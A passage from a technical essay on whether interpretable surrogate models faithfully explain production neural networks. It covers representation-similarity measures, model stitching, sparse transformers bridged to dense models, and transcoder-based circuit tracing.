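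The other is a sparse basis, in which individual units are meaningful. Klabunde and colleagues point out that it makes no sense to treat rotated representations as equivalent when the axes already have meanings, as in word embeddings with an axis from "dark" to "bright". Rotating a surrogate's activations would turn each readable unit into an unreadable mixture without changing any of the three scores. A high score can therefore support the claim that the two layers arrange inputs similarly, but it cannot show that any particular unit of the surrogate corresponds to something in the production model.

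### Testing the measures against what networks can do

*Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, 2021) treats similarity measures like diagnostic tests. A good measure should respond to changes that affect what a network can do, and not to other changes.

One study tested three similarity measures, CKA, Procrustes distance and PWCCA, on the last layer of BERT, a language model. It deleted the layer's principal components (directions ordered by how much the activations vary along them), smallest first, until the measured change exceeded the distance between two copies of BERT trained from different random starts. CKA crossed that threshold only after 97% of the components were gone. By then, the accuracy of a simple classifier that predicts a sentence's sentiment from the activations had dropped from 80% to 63%, where guessing gives 50%. Procrustes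 distance crossed its threshold at about 85% of components and PWCCA at about 55%. But PWCCA was too sensitive to the random start. The PWCCA distance between the seventh layers of two BERT copies was larger than the distance between the seventh layer and any other layer of the same copy.

Ding and colleagues then checked whether larger distances go with larger differences in ability. The table gives some of their rank correlations for language models, where 1 means perfect agreement.

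| What varied between models | Ability compared | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer and random start | Telling whether a sentence answers a question | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| Components deleted and random start | Reading sentiment | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Random start of fine-tuning | Accuracy on sentences built to defeat a shortcut | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Random starts of pretraining and fine-tuning | Accuracy on a stress test with numbers | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

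The bottom row is closest to the surrogate problem because it covers models of the same kind that do the same job and differ on unfamiliar inputs. None of the measures helps much there. CKA's formula multiplies squared quantities together, so a few directions with large variance dominate the result, whether or not the end model uses them.

### Changing the score without changing the function

CKA can also fall when nothing important has changed. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, copied a set of activations and shifted all but a fraction $\rho$ of the points by a distance $c$ in one direction. They proved that for $\rho \le 1/2$, as $c$ grows, the CKA between original and copy tends to

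$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho} \cdot \frac{\|\text{mean of the unshifted points}\|^2}{\text{mean of } \|x\|^2} \cdot \sqrt{d_{\text{eff}}},$$

where $d_{\text{eff}}$ estimates how many dimensions the activations really occupy. If the next layer's weights are orthogonal to the shift, the shift has no effect on the network at all. Moving a single point has the same effect as moving all the others, so one outlier among 10,000 inputs makes the first factor about 0.0001.

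Davari and colleagues took a nine-layer image classifier trained on CIFAR-10 and shifted part of its last hidden layer's activations in a direction that crossed no boundary between classes. CKA between the original and shifted activations dropped to nearly zero, although the same linear classifier sorted both with over 90% accuracy. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) repeated the test and also found that CKA fell while the classes stayed separable.

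Davari and colleagues then retrained the classifier so that the CKA values between its own layers followed a chosen pattern while its outputs stayed close to the original's. Accuracy was 85.9% before retraining, 85.5% after they raised all the values, 85.4% after they lowered them, and 85.5% after they made the grid of values look like a Christmas tree. This is weaker evidence than the shift, because retraining altered weights throughout the network and similar accuracy doesn't prove that it still works the same way inside. Davari and colleagues also concede that the problematic changes may never arise in many applications.

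High values can also be misleading. They found high CKA between the early layers of a properly trained network, one trained on random labels and an untrained one, even though the filters looked nothing alike. Stitching has the same weakness near the input, as the control with random weights showed.

### Rewriting a network exactly

Work from 2026 removes the doubt about retraining by changing activations in ways that provably leave the function alone. Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, multiplied a classifier's last hidden layer by an invertible matrix and the following weights by its inverse. Every prediction stayed the same. For each input, Cain compared the ten nearest neighbours before and after. The overlap, counted as shared neighbours divided by all neighbours on either list, averaged 0.72, which corresponds to about eight of the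 ten surviving. (Cain describes this as 28% of neighbours changing, but 28% is the unshared part of the combined list.)

How far activations can be rewritten without changing a model's function depends on where they are in the network. Karasan (2026) explains in *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations* that normalisation steps limit exact rewriting of this kind to rotations in a transformer's residual stream. Karasan rotated the activations of five language models and found that a common way of counting their significant components gave different counts for the same model, while scores that ignore rotation did not change. CKA is defined so that rotations do not affect it.

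*Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (Theiss, Saxe and colleagues, 2026) studies networks with one nonlinear hidden layer. It shows that a broad class of function-preserving rewrites reduces to three operations: adding neurons whose effects cancel or whose outputs are unused, duplicating neurons, and rescaling them. It compares the geometry of two networks by correlating the inner products between inputs' activations, which CKA also uses. This correlation could be near zero for networks computing exactly the same function and high for networks computing different functions.

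The range of possible scores grows with the network's width until it reaches limits that don't depend on the function the network computes. For ReLU-type networks and $P$ test inputs in general position (which requires inputs with at least $P-1$ dimensions), $P(P-1)/2 - 1$ neurons beyond the minimum are enough to bring the correlation with any reference arbitrarily close to 1 or −1. For 100 inputs, that is 4,949 extra neurons.

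These networks could exist, but training may rarely produce them. Theiss and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, all the smallest-weight versions of a network share one geometry, in which each feature is weighted by its contribution to the output. Penalties on large weights push training toward these versions. But a surrogate is trained for sparsity and a production model for performance, so it would be risky to assume that both end up with the same geometry, even if they compute the same thing.

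### Do capable models converge anyway?

A surrogate might resemble its production model only because all good models are alike, which is known as the "Anna Karenina" scenario. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, that networks trained on different data for different purposes converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they become more capable. Their main evidence was that, as vision and language models improve, an image's nearest neighbours in the vision model increasingly correspond to its caption's nearest neighbours in the language model.

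Some of this agreement is due to chance. Linear CKA between two tables of independent random numbers, with $d$ neurons and $n$ inputs, is roughly $d/(n+d)$, which is 0.80 for 4,096 neurons and 1,000 inputs. Real activations occupy fewer dimensions, so their baseline is lower. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) recommends a debiased version that removes this effect. Overlap among the $k$ nearest neighbours has a much smaller chance baseline of $k/(n-1)$, or 1% for ten neighbours among 1,001 inputs.

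Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, corrected similarity scores for chance. They repeatedly shuffled which input in one model was paired with which in the other, recomputed the score each time, and rescaled the real score so that values typical of shuffled data count as zero. They also corrected for reporting the best score over all pairs of layers, which favours deeper models because they have more pairs. After these corrections, the convergence in global measures such as CKA largely disappeared, but agreement about which inputs are close to each other remained. They proposed an "Aristotelian" hypothesis instead, that models converge on these neighbour relationships.

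Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) dispute the correction in *From Plato to Aristotle*. They show that calibrating a maximum over layers can remove a real trend, because the chance level of that maximum depends on how many dimensions the activations occupy. For the LLaMA-1 models, this calibration changed the trend between CKA and model size from 0.68 to −0.85. The trend kept its sign when they calibrated CKA at a fixed layer, in the middle or at the end. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question, which seems right.

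Theory doesn't settle it either. *Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) proves that if affine maps match two networks exactly at two adjacent layers, and the networks meet some conditions on how they use the earlier layer's neurons, then at least a fraction $m/d$ of those neurons match one-to-one up to scaling. Here $m$ is the smallest number of neurons whose nonlinearity the layer must use to do the task, and $d$ is the layer's width. If $m$ is 300, the theorem guarantees matches for 75% of the neurons in a layer of 400 but only 7% in a layer of 4,096. Theiss and colleagues similarly object that hard tasks need not narrow down the solutions when networks have spare capacity, as large production models presumably do.

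The more that models converge on similar representations, the less informative a high similarity score would be for validating a surrogate, just as a stitching test is uninformative if every pair of competent models passes it. The right baseline is therefore the score of other models of similar ability, not the score on shuffled inputs, and the surrogate should clearly exceed it.

### Using a score next to a stitch

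A similarity score is still useful alongside stitching, since no trained map can inflate it. Scores also take little enough compute to calculate for every pair of layers. Kornblith and colleagues found that CKA identifies corresponding layers in networks trained from different starts where CCA-based measures fail, so CKA is a reasonable way to choose where to cut. It cannot replace stitching, or even serve as the objective for training a stitch, because, as Csiszárik and colleagues note, rotating the mapped activations leaves CKA unchanged but usually ruins them as input for the end model.

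CKA and stitching can disagree in either direction. Csiszárik and colleagues stitched a network to itself and trained the stitching map to lower CKA while preserving accuracy. CKA fell below 0.7 with accuracy essentially unchanged, whereas stitches between separately trained ResNets averaged 0.92. *Causes of Catastrophic Forgetting in Class-Incremental Semantic Segmentation* (2022) compared an image-labelling network before and after it learned new classes. In the later part of the network, CKA showed only minor changes where stitching showed severe ones.

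A good surrogate may well score low, because much of what a production model's activations contain is irrelevant to any one behaviour. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) derives how much irrelevant noise can lower CKA. If two models share the same $k$-dimensional activations on $P$ inputs and one also has strong noise in many other dimensions, CKA falls to the order of $\sqrt{k/P}$ or less, which is about 0.1 for $k = 10$ and $P = 1{,}000$.

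The two sorting programs show both errors. We can treat the three positions in the list as three neurons and compare the programs' states after one step. On the four inputs where the states are identical, CKA is exactly 1, even though the programs behave differently when the first number is overwritten with a 9. Across all six inputs, CKA is only 0.22, but insertion sort can take over from selection sort and finish sorting every list correctly.

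## Training a sparse surrogate together with its bridges to a dense model

The methods described so far compare two finished models. Gao and colleagues instead trained a surrogate from the start to match an existing model, connecting the two with a bridge at every layer. The existing model is an ordinary four-layer dense transformer that stands in for a production model, although it is far smaller than any in commercial use.

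### Forcing most weights to zero

The surrogate is a weight-sparse transformer, similar in design to GPT-2, that learns to predict the next token of Python code. After each training step, the training program keeps the largest entries of every weight matrix and sets the others to zero. It keeps all the entries at first, then gradually reduces the number to a target, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

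Gao and colleagues also place a milder limit on activations, usually keeping one value in four. They use a function called AbsTopK, which keeps the $k$ values with the largest magnitude and sets the rest to zero. With $k = 1$, it turns (0.2, −3, 1, 0.5) into (0, −3, 0, 0).

Sparsity is supposed to counteract superposition, the hypothesized tendency of a dense network to store more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons in overlapping patterns. Every extra neuron or residual-stream coordinate (a "channel") that carries a concept uses up connections, so concepts are harder to spread when each neuron can have only a few. Training then tends to keep each concept in one place, and fewer parts of the network take part in any one behaviour.

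To measure the effect, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 small tasks, each a choice between two ways of continuing a piece of code. For each task they searched for the smallest circuit that still reaches a given loss when every other node is frozen at its average activation. They compared a sparse and a dense model with about the same pretraining loss, since a weaker model might have smaller circuits just because it does less. The sparse model's circuits were roughly 16 times smaller.

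With the total number of weights fixed, setting more of them to zero made the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improved both. However, the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still describes it as difficult to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

In February 2026 a researcher in the Anthropic Fellows Program replicated the basic comparison on children's stories, in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*. Sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model on two of three tasks. On the third, only two of the sparse models did, and by a smaller margin. (As the title suggests, the post also questions whether the pruned circuits describe the sparse model itself.)

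### Why a separate sparse model needs a link

A sparse model that predicts code as well as a dense one may compute its predictions differently. Gao and colleagues found that tokens that are hard for their sparse models are mostly hard for dense ones too, and the correlation is about as strong as between two dense models trained from different random starts. This is some evidence that the models are similar, but it only concerns their outputs.

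A circuit that determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two provides better evidence. It estimates how deeply the list is nested by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text. If this account is right, a very long list should dilute the signal, and the model should close a nested list with one bracket too few. The sparse model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. The sparse model's circuit could therefore be used to predict an error in dense models without any bridge. The prediction isn't very specific, though, since many ways of counting brackets could fail on long lists.

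Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, looked directly for circuits shared by dense and sparse models and found little overlap. They trained transformers of the same design, at several levels of sparsity, to choose the next step of simple logical proofs. They extracted circuits, grouped the connections by properties such as layer and type of component, and compared the ten highest-scoring groups in a dense model with those in a model that had 75% of its weights at zero. On proofs that both models got right, the number of groups on both lists divided by the number on at least one list averaged 0.163, compared with 0.155 for random selection weighted by score.

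At other levels of sparsity, the overlap was above the average for random selection, so this result doesn't hold generally. But it shows that we can't assume a sparse model's circuit is also the dense model's circuit, even when both models have the same design and learn the same task.

### What a bridge consists of

Each attention block and each MLP block counts as one sublayer, so a four-layer transformer has eight sublayers. Gao and colleagues place a bridge before each of them. Bridge $i$ has two parts:

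- The encoder $f_i$ turns the dense model's residual stream into the surrogate's. It is a linear map followed by AbsTopK.
- The decoder $g_i$ turns the surrogate's residual stream back into the dense model's. It is a linear map only.

Gao and colleagues compare the bridge with a sparse autoencoder, a standard tool that encodes a model's activations using a few active units from a long list and then reconstructs the activations from those units. An ordinary sparse autoencoder can use whatever units give a good reconstruction, but a bridge has to use the surrogate's own channels. Each unit therefore comes with a small number of weights that show how the surrogate computes it and what the surrogate does with it.

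The encoder can't match the surrogate's activations perfectly because AbsTopK sets most of the encoder's outputs to zero, while the surrogate's residual stream rarely contains exact zeros. The damage may be limited because the surrogate's next sublayer also reads only the channels with the largest values.

### The training losses

Let $h_i^d$ and $h_i^s$ be the residual streams of the dense and sparse models just before sublayer $i$. Let $T_i^d$ and $T_i^s$ be the rest of each model, from sublayer $i$ through to its prediction, and let $y^d$ be the dense model's ordinary prediction. For $L$ sublayers, the bridge losses are

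$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NMSE}} = \sum_{i=1}^{L} \Big[\text{NMSE}\big(f_i(h_i^d),\, h_i^s\big) + \text{NMSE}\big(g_i(h_i^s),\, h_i^d\big)\Big],$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{d \to s} = \sum_{i=1}^{L} \text{KL}\big(y^d \,\|\, T_i^s(f_i(h_i^d))\big), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{s \to d} = \sum_{i=1}^{L} \text{KL}\big(y^d \,\|\, T_i^d(g_i(h_i^s))\big).$$

Normalised mean squared error (NMSE) is the squared error divided by a measure of the target's size, usually its variance. Without the division, layers with large activations would dominate the sum, and the surrogate might be able to lower the error just by shrinking its activations.

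| Loss | What it compares | Closest method in ordinary stitching |
|---|---|---|
| $\mathcal{L}_{\text{NMSE}}$ | Translated activations with the other model's real ones | Direct matching, in both directions |
| $\mathcal{L}_{d \to s}$ | Dense front and sparse end with the dense model | Task-loss matching with soft labels |
| $\mathcal{L}_{s \to d}$ | Sparse front and dense end with the dense model | Task-loss matching with soft labels |

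The surrogate is also trained with the usual next-token loss, which keeps it good at predicting text when it runs alone. Training updates the encoders, the decoders and the surrogate's weights, but not the dense model.

In ordinary stitching with soft labels, the hybrid learns to imitate the model it ends in. Here, a hybrid that ends in the surrogate must still match the dense model's predictions, which makes sense because the purpose is to explain the dense model.

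Combining the two kinds of loss should reduce the main weakness of each. The NMSE term discourages activations that the end model would never produce itself, and the KL terms shift the emphasis to differences that affect predictions. How well this works depends on the weight of each term, which Gao and colleagues don't state.

### 256 mixtures, of which training covers 14

At each of the eight sublayers, a hybrid could use either the dense version or the sparse one, which gives $2^8 = 256$ combinations, including the two original models. Gao and colleagues write that they would ideally train on all the combinations, but their KL losses cover only hybrids that switch models once.

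With a bridge before each sublayer and two directions, there are 16 such runs. Two switch before the first sublayer, so the front model supplies only the token embeddings. The other 14 mix sublayers from both models. That leaves $256 - 2 - 14 = 240$ mixtures that switch at least twice and never occur in the surrogate's training.

If all the bridge losses were exactly zero, the missing mixtures would not matter. Every translation would give the activations that the next sublayer normally receives, so a hybrid could switch any number of times and still match the dense model's predictions, at least on the training data. In practice, each switch introduces some error, which later sublayers can amplify. Gao and colleagues state in the caption of their method diagram that all paths through a mix of layers still perform well, but the losses don't directly train for that, and the paper reports no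 test of it.

Training never includes hybrids that switch from the dense model to the surrogate for one middle sublayer and then switch back, so these hybrids could serve as a fresh test. If such a hybrid worked, that would be fairly direct evidence that the surrogate's sublayer does the same job as the dense one it replaces.

### Steering the dense model through the surrogate

Gao and colleagues tested whether a meaningful change in the surrogate has the expected effect in the dense model. They pruned the surrogate to find its circuit for a task, then hand-picked one channel that mattered to the task and seemed to encode a recognisable feature.

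The next step was to run the surrogate on two prompts that differ in that feature. Let $a_t$ be the channel's activation at token $t$ on the prompt in use, and $a'_t$ its activation on the contrasting prompt. The change to the dense model at token $t$ is

$$\Delta_t = s \cdot r \cdot (a'_t - a_t)\, w_c,$$

where $w_c$ is the part of the decoder that translates channel $c$, a list of numbers as long as the dense model's residual stream is wide. The factor $s$ is the steering strength, from 0 (no change) to 1 (the full difference). The factor $r$ corrects for scale. It is needed because the bridges learned to translate the residual stream itself, while the intervention acts on what a sublayer reads from the stream after a normalisation step. For the same reason, the change can affect the output only through the sublayer that reads it.

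The first test concerned closing quotation marks. One channel at the input to the surrogate's last attention layer was positive for one type of quotation mark and negative for the other. Gao and colleagues gave the dense model a string that opened with a double quote, then added the translated change towards a single quote to its activations. The dense model's probability of closing with a single quote rose steeply as the strength of the change increased.

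In the second test, the dense model had to put a colon after "while True" but a new line after "return True". A channel at the input to the surrogate's last MLP layer was strongly negative on lines that begin with "if", "while" or "except", all of which should end in a colon. Gao and colleagues gave the dense model "return True" and steered towards "while True". The probability of a colon rose, but less steeply than the single quote had. (The caption of Gao and colleagues' graph describes this test the other way round, but its axis label agrees with the text.)

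The text gives no numbers for either result. The graphs show probabilities on logarithmic scales, from 0.01 to 1 for the single quote and from 0.0001 to 1 for the colon, so a steep rise can still end at a modest probability. Gao and colleagues claim only that the results are consistent with at least partly successful editing.

The tests are some evidence, since none of the losses trained the models to respond to changes in a single channel. The quote result suggests that the surrogate's channel corresponds to a direction that the dense model's last attention layer uses to choose a quotation mark, but it doesn't show that the dense model computes the quote type in the same way as the surrogate. If the dense model represents quote type along some direction at that layer, a decoder trained to reconstruct its activations is likely to find that direction, however the earlier layers computed it.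 Both interventions were also in the fourth and last layer, after most of the computation.

### Missing comparisons

Gao and colleagues' graphs have two reference lines, marked "no steering" and "random". The first is presumably the dense model's probability without any change. The second could be the effect of a random change or the probability expected from guessing between two answers, and the paper doesn't explain which. This is important because only a comparison with a random change of the same size would show that the direction matters.

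Several other comparisons are missing:

- Steering without a surrogate. A researcher could subtract the dense model's own activations on double-quoted prompts from those on single-quoted prompts, and add the difference. If this worked equally well, the steering test would give little reason to prefer the surrogate.
- Other channels. Changes of the same size through channels unrelated to the task should have little effect on the choice of quote.
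- Side effects. A precise edit should leave the dense model's other predictions alone.
- A surrogate trained without the bridge losses, with bridges fitted afterwards. This would show how much the joint training contributes.
- The hybrids. The paper reports neither the final bridge losses nor how well the hybrids predict, so there is no stitching penalty to compare with those from earlier work.

The researchers also report these tests for only two of their 20 tasks, and they chose a channel by hand in each. They don't say how many other channels or tasks they tried.

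Another reason for caution about the quote circuit is that, as Gao and colleagues remark, it resembles the one in a sparse model that had no bridges. Perhaps every competent model closes strings this way, including the dense one. But the bridges may equally have had no influence on the circuit, and sparse training may produce it regardless of what the dense model does. A much better test case would be a behaviour that unbridged sparse models and dense models implement with different mechanisms.

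### Two surrogates for one dense model

Gao and colleagues used a different surrogate for the colon test than for the quote test. They had bridged each sparse model to the same dense model, and they used each for only one task. They don't say why they changed surrogates, and they don't compare the two.

Such a comparison would be informative and fairly easy. Both decoders write into the same dense model, so their directions share one set of coordinates. A researcher could find the quote circuit in each surrogate, translate each quote channel into the dense model, and check whether the two directions coincide and whether the circuits have the same steps.

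Agreement between the two surrogates would show that the explanation didn't arise by chance in one training run. It would be weaker evidence that the explanation is true, because both surrogates were trained in the same way and may share a bias toward simple solutions. If the dense model used a complicated mechanism, both could replace it with the same simple one.

Disagreement between surrogates would be more conclusive. If two surrogates had equally low bridge losses but used different steps for the same task, at least one would be wrong about the dense model, or describe only part of it, at the level of detail where they differ. A low bridge loss would therefore not be enough to identify the right mechanism.

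### Agreement that training builds in

A successful ordinary stitch is at least evidence about two models that nobody trained to fit each other. When the surrogate is trained together with its bridges, training adjusts the surrogate's own weights until the hybrids work, so good hybrid performance mainly shows that training succeeded. Testing the hybrids on new inputs of the same kind only rules out memorisation.

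Bridges impose many more constraints than a single stitch. For example, let insertion sort be the production model and selection sort the surrogate, with a bridge after the first step. If the bridge passes the list on unchanged, insertion sort can always finish what selection sort began, so $\mathcal{L}_{s \to d}$ is zero. The reverse hybrid fails on 2 3 1 and 3 2 1, so $\mathcal{L}_{d \to s}$ detects a difference that a one-way stitch would miss.

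A trained encoder could hide that difference again. Only three lists can occur after insertion sort's first step: 1 2 3, 1 3 2 and 2 3 1. A linear map can turn 2 3 1 into 1 3 2 and leave the other two unchanged, after which selection sort always finishes correctly. The NMSE term would still penalize the mismatch, because insertion sort takes the inputs 2 3 1 and 3 2 1 to the same list, 2 3 1, while selection sort takes them to two different ones, and no map can turn one list into two different lists. Joint training would therefore push the surrogate to change its first step, as an explanation of insertion sort should.

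The two models can match perfectly at every bridge and still differ. Bridges compare the models only between sublayers, so the two versions of a sublayer may compute the same result by different means. For example, insertion sort can look for a number's place from the left or from the right, and the list after the step is the same. The two versions may also respond differently to states that never occur in the training data, such as a list whose first number someone has overwritten with a 9.

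Training the surrogate to agree with the dense model is no objection to the finished surrogate, because what matters is whether it now works like the dense model. But because the agreement was trained in, evidence for this has to come from tests outside the training losses, such as interventions, mixtures that switch between the two models several times, and unfamiliar inputs. Stitching the surrogate to a different dense model of similar ability would also help. If it fitted that model equally well, the match would not be specific to the model it is supposed to explain.

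### What it costs

Weight-sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense ones, both to train and to run. Much of the difference is due to hardware. Graphics chips multiply matrices quickly by moving large, regular blocks of numbers, and scattered nonzero weights break up the blocks. Gao and colleagues put the speed of Nvidia's H100 chip at about 989 trillion operations per second on the units built for dense matrices, and about 60 trillion on everything else. Training also computes updates for all the weights, including those that end up at zero. Better software could reduce the gap, but Gao and colleagues think sparse models can never be as efficient as dense ones.

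Bridges increase the computation needed for training. If every hybrid runs at every training step, then with eight sublayers, the hybrids that end in the surrogate run $8 + 7 + \dots + 1 = 36$ sparse sublayers in total, on top of the eight in the surrogate's own run. That is 5.5 times the sparse computation of ordinary training, before counting the hybrids that end in the dense model. The extra work grows with the square of the depth, so for a 32-layer model, with 64 sublayers, the factor would be 33.5. Training on a random selection of hybrids at each step would avoid most of this extra work but make training noisier.

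For these reasons, Gao and colleagues don't expect to explain a whole frontier model this way, though they suggest that a surrogate bridged on one narrow but important kind of task might be feasible. In a post announcing the work, Gao says the main goal is to build a fully interpretable model of moderate size, perhaps as capable as GPT-3, rather than to explain existing models.

### Work on bridges since 2025

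Bridges have received much less follow-up than sparse training itself. In the abstract of their ICML 2026 version, Gao and colleagues still call the results on dense models preliminary. The February 2026 replication, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, reports results only for ordinary sparse models, although its released code can train bridges.

One other bridged model is public, asher577's *ss_bridges_d1024_f0.015625* on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. It is a two-layer surrogate with one weight in 64 nonzero, trained on 3 billion tokens of simple stories and bridged to a small dense model. The release includes no evaluation, but it would be a convenient place to start because its four sublayers allow only 16 mixtures, and a researcher could run them all.

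Other groups have tried to avoid a separate surrogate. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes training an existing model further to make its attention connections sparse. In tests on GPT-2, attention patterns before and after this training overlapped more than expected by chance, but only to a limited extent, and the paper concludes that the training partly reorganises the computation. The sparse model therefore doesn't necessarily explain the original, even though it started from the original's weights.

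Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, stay closer to the original model by splitting its weight matrices into sparse factors. They argue that both auxiliary sparse representations and newly trained sparse models take a lot of extra computation and may not be faithful to the dense model. If such a decomposition is faithful and takes little computation for large models, there will be much less practical reason to use bridges, because the decomposition needs no translation between two separate networks.

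## Replacing single layers of a model with interpretable ones

The other kind of surrogate is an interpretable part substituted into the production model. It needs no bridge or stitching layer because it reads from and writes to that model's residual stream. Researchers usually evaluate it by measuring how much the swap increases next-token loss.

That increase means little without a baseline. The residual stream carries the other layers' results past the replaced component, so a model may perform fairly well even if the replacement does nothing useful. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) therefore also measured the loss when the layer always returns its average output. With a good replacement, the loss should be much closer to the original model's than to this baseline.

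### Transcoders

Their replacement for an MLP layer, the transcoder, has one wide hidden layer. For an MLP input $x$, it computes

$$z(x) = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \text{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,z(x) + b_{\text{dec}},$$

where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Training minimises

$$\|\text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x)\|^2 + \lambda \|z(x)\|_1.$$

The first term rewards accuracy. The second penalises the sum of the hidden activations, so only a few hidden units, or "features", are active on any token. Each feature has an encoder vector, which determines when it activates, and a decoder vector, which it adds to the output.

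These two vectors make it easy to trace how layers interact. A feature's direct contribution to a feature in a later layer is its activation times the dot product of its decoder vector with the later feature's encoder vector. Only the activation depends on the input. Dunefsky and colleagues used this to work out what one feature in GPT-2 small responds to without looking at any text that activates it. They traced its inputs to features for semicolons, years and surnames, guessed that it marks semicolons between references in a citation, and then confirmed this on real examples.

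On three models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, transcoders did at least as well as sparse autoencoders at the same sparsity. On prompts such as "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", a few transcoder features in one layer recovered most of GPT-2 small's preference for later years, although even the full transcoder did worse than the original layer.

Replacing a single layer can still make a model much worse. In *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) replaced one MLP in the small model Pythia 160M with a transcoder, and the loss rose to that of an early version of Pythia trained on only 25% of the data.

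### Replacing every MLP at once

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) extended the idea to whole models in *Circuit Tracing*. They trained a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. They replaced every MLP output with the transcoder's reconstruction, left the attention layers unchanged, and called the result a replacement model.

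For an 18-layer language model, the largest version had 10 million features, of which 88 were active on an average token, and a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%. Its most likely next token matched the original model's in 50% of cases, in a test limited to tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, a version with 30 million features had an error of 21.7%.

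A replacement model that disagrees with the original half the time is a poor guide to any particular answer. Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a "local" version for each prompt they study, using values recorded while the original model processes that prompt:

| Part of the model | Replacement model | Local replacement model |
|---|---|---|
| MLP outputs | Transcoder's reconstruction | Reconstruction plus a recorded error term |
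| Attention patterns | Computed afresh | Fixed at the original's values |
| Normalisation factors | Computed afresh | Fixed at the original's values |
| Match with the original's output | Same top token in 50% of cases | Exact |

The error term at each layer and token is the original MLP output minus the transcoder's reconstruction. Adding it back makes the local model's output match the original model's exactly, so the match is not evidence that the features are correct. Even a transcoder that always returned zero would produce an exact match, because the error terms would then equal the full MLP outputs.

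Measuring how much of the output depends on the error terms is more informative. For a given prompt, Ameisen and colleagues draw an attribution graph whose edges show how much each feature, input token or error term contributes to later features and to the output. Their replacement score is the share of influence on the output that originates in the prompt's tokens rather than in error terms. In one example, the score was 0.61 with a cross-layer transcoder and 0.37 with a separate transcoder for each layer.

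Error terms can hide behaviour an overseer cares about. Claude refused a request for malware disguised with scrambled spelling and capitals, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the graph could not show what had triggered the refusal. *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a similar problem with transcoders for the 2-billion-parameter model Gemma 2. On some prompts, ablating essentially all the most active features left the output unchanged, which the paper attributes at least partly to information in the error term.

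Because the attention patterns are held fixed, the graph also doesn't explain how the model computes them. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later stops at "Aunt", the graph shows that the model predicts "Sally" because that word appeared earlier. It doesn't show why the model attended to that word, which is the interesting part of the computation.

### Perturbation tests

The local model matches the original by construction, so Ameisen and colleagues test it with interventions. They change a group of features in the original model and check whether later features and the output respond as the graph predicts.

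For the sum 36 + 59, the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku has one pathway for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the answer. Reversing the sign of the features for a number ending in 6 disrupted the last-digit pathway and left the size pathways mostly intact. The model answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 and 9 in the last place. But reversing the features for the 9 gave 91, whereas adding 6 and 6 in the last place would give 92.

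Across many pairs of features, the influence shown in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of ablating the earlier feature. Ameisen and colleagues also perturbed the local model and the original in the same way and compared the resulting changes. One layer later, the changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean the same direction) and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The discrepancies grew considerably over later layers.

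This is evidence for the strongest of the four claims, matching interventions, but only for short stretches of computation. The case studies are also fairly lenient tests, because they usually change several features together, at whichever layers give the largest effect, and keep attention fixed. Larger transcoders had lower reconstruction error but predicted the effects of perturbations slightly worse, so reconstruction error is not a reliable measure of shared mechanism.

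### Replacing features with their descriptions

People interpret a transcoder by reading short descriptions of its features rather than its vectors, and a successful swap doesn't test those descriptions. Paulo and Belrose, at the research group EleutherAI, tested them by replacing the features' activations with ones predicted from the descriptions.

Paulo and Belrose's transcoder had 32,768 features, with 32 active on each token. A language model wrote a one-sentence explanation of each feature from texts that activate it. Llama 3 8B then read an explanation and a new text, and rated from 0 to 10 how active the feature should be on the text's last token. They rescaled the ratings so that each feature's predicted activations had roughly the same distribution as its real ones, kept the 32 largest predictions, and passed them to the transcoder's decoder.

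Simulating every feature this way gave about as high a loss as setting the layer's output to zero. The loss matched that of a version of Pythia trained on only 10–15% of the data. Simulating only a random subset of the features gave a worse result than setting those features to zero.

The main cause was false positives. Even if the simulator correctly identified 99% of inactive features, it would wrongly activate more than 300 on every token, ten times the number that should be active. Its measured accuracy on inactive features was about 80%, which implies around 6,500 false positives per token. The rescaling removed most of them but also turned off many features that should have been active.

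The experiment shows that a transcoder can reproduce a layer far better than the written descriptions of its features can. The descriptions may still be useful to people, since one such as "surnames" can be broadly right but too vague to predict when a feature is inactive. The simulator may also have contributed to the poor result, because Llama 3 8B is a weak model by current standards.

### Mixture of Decoders

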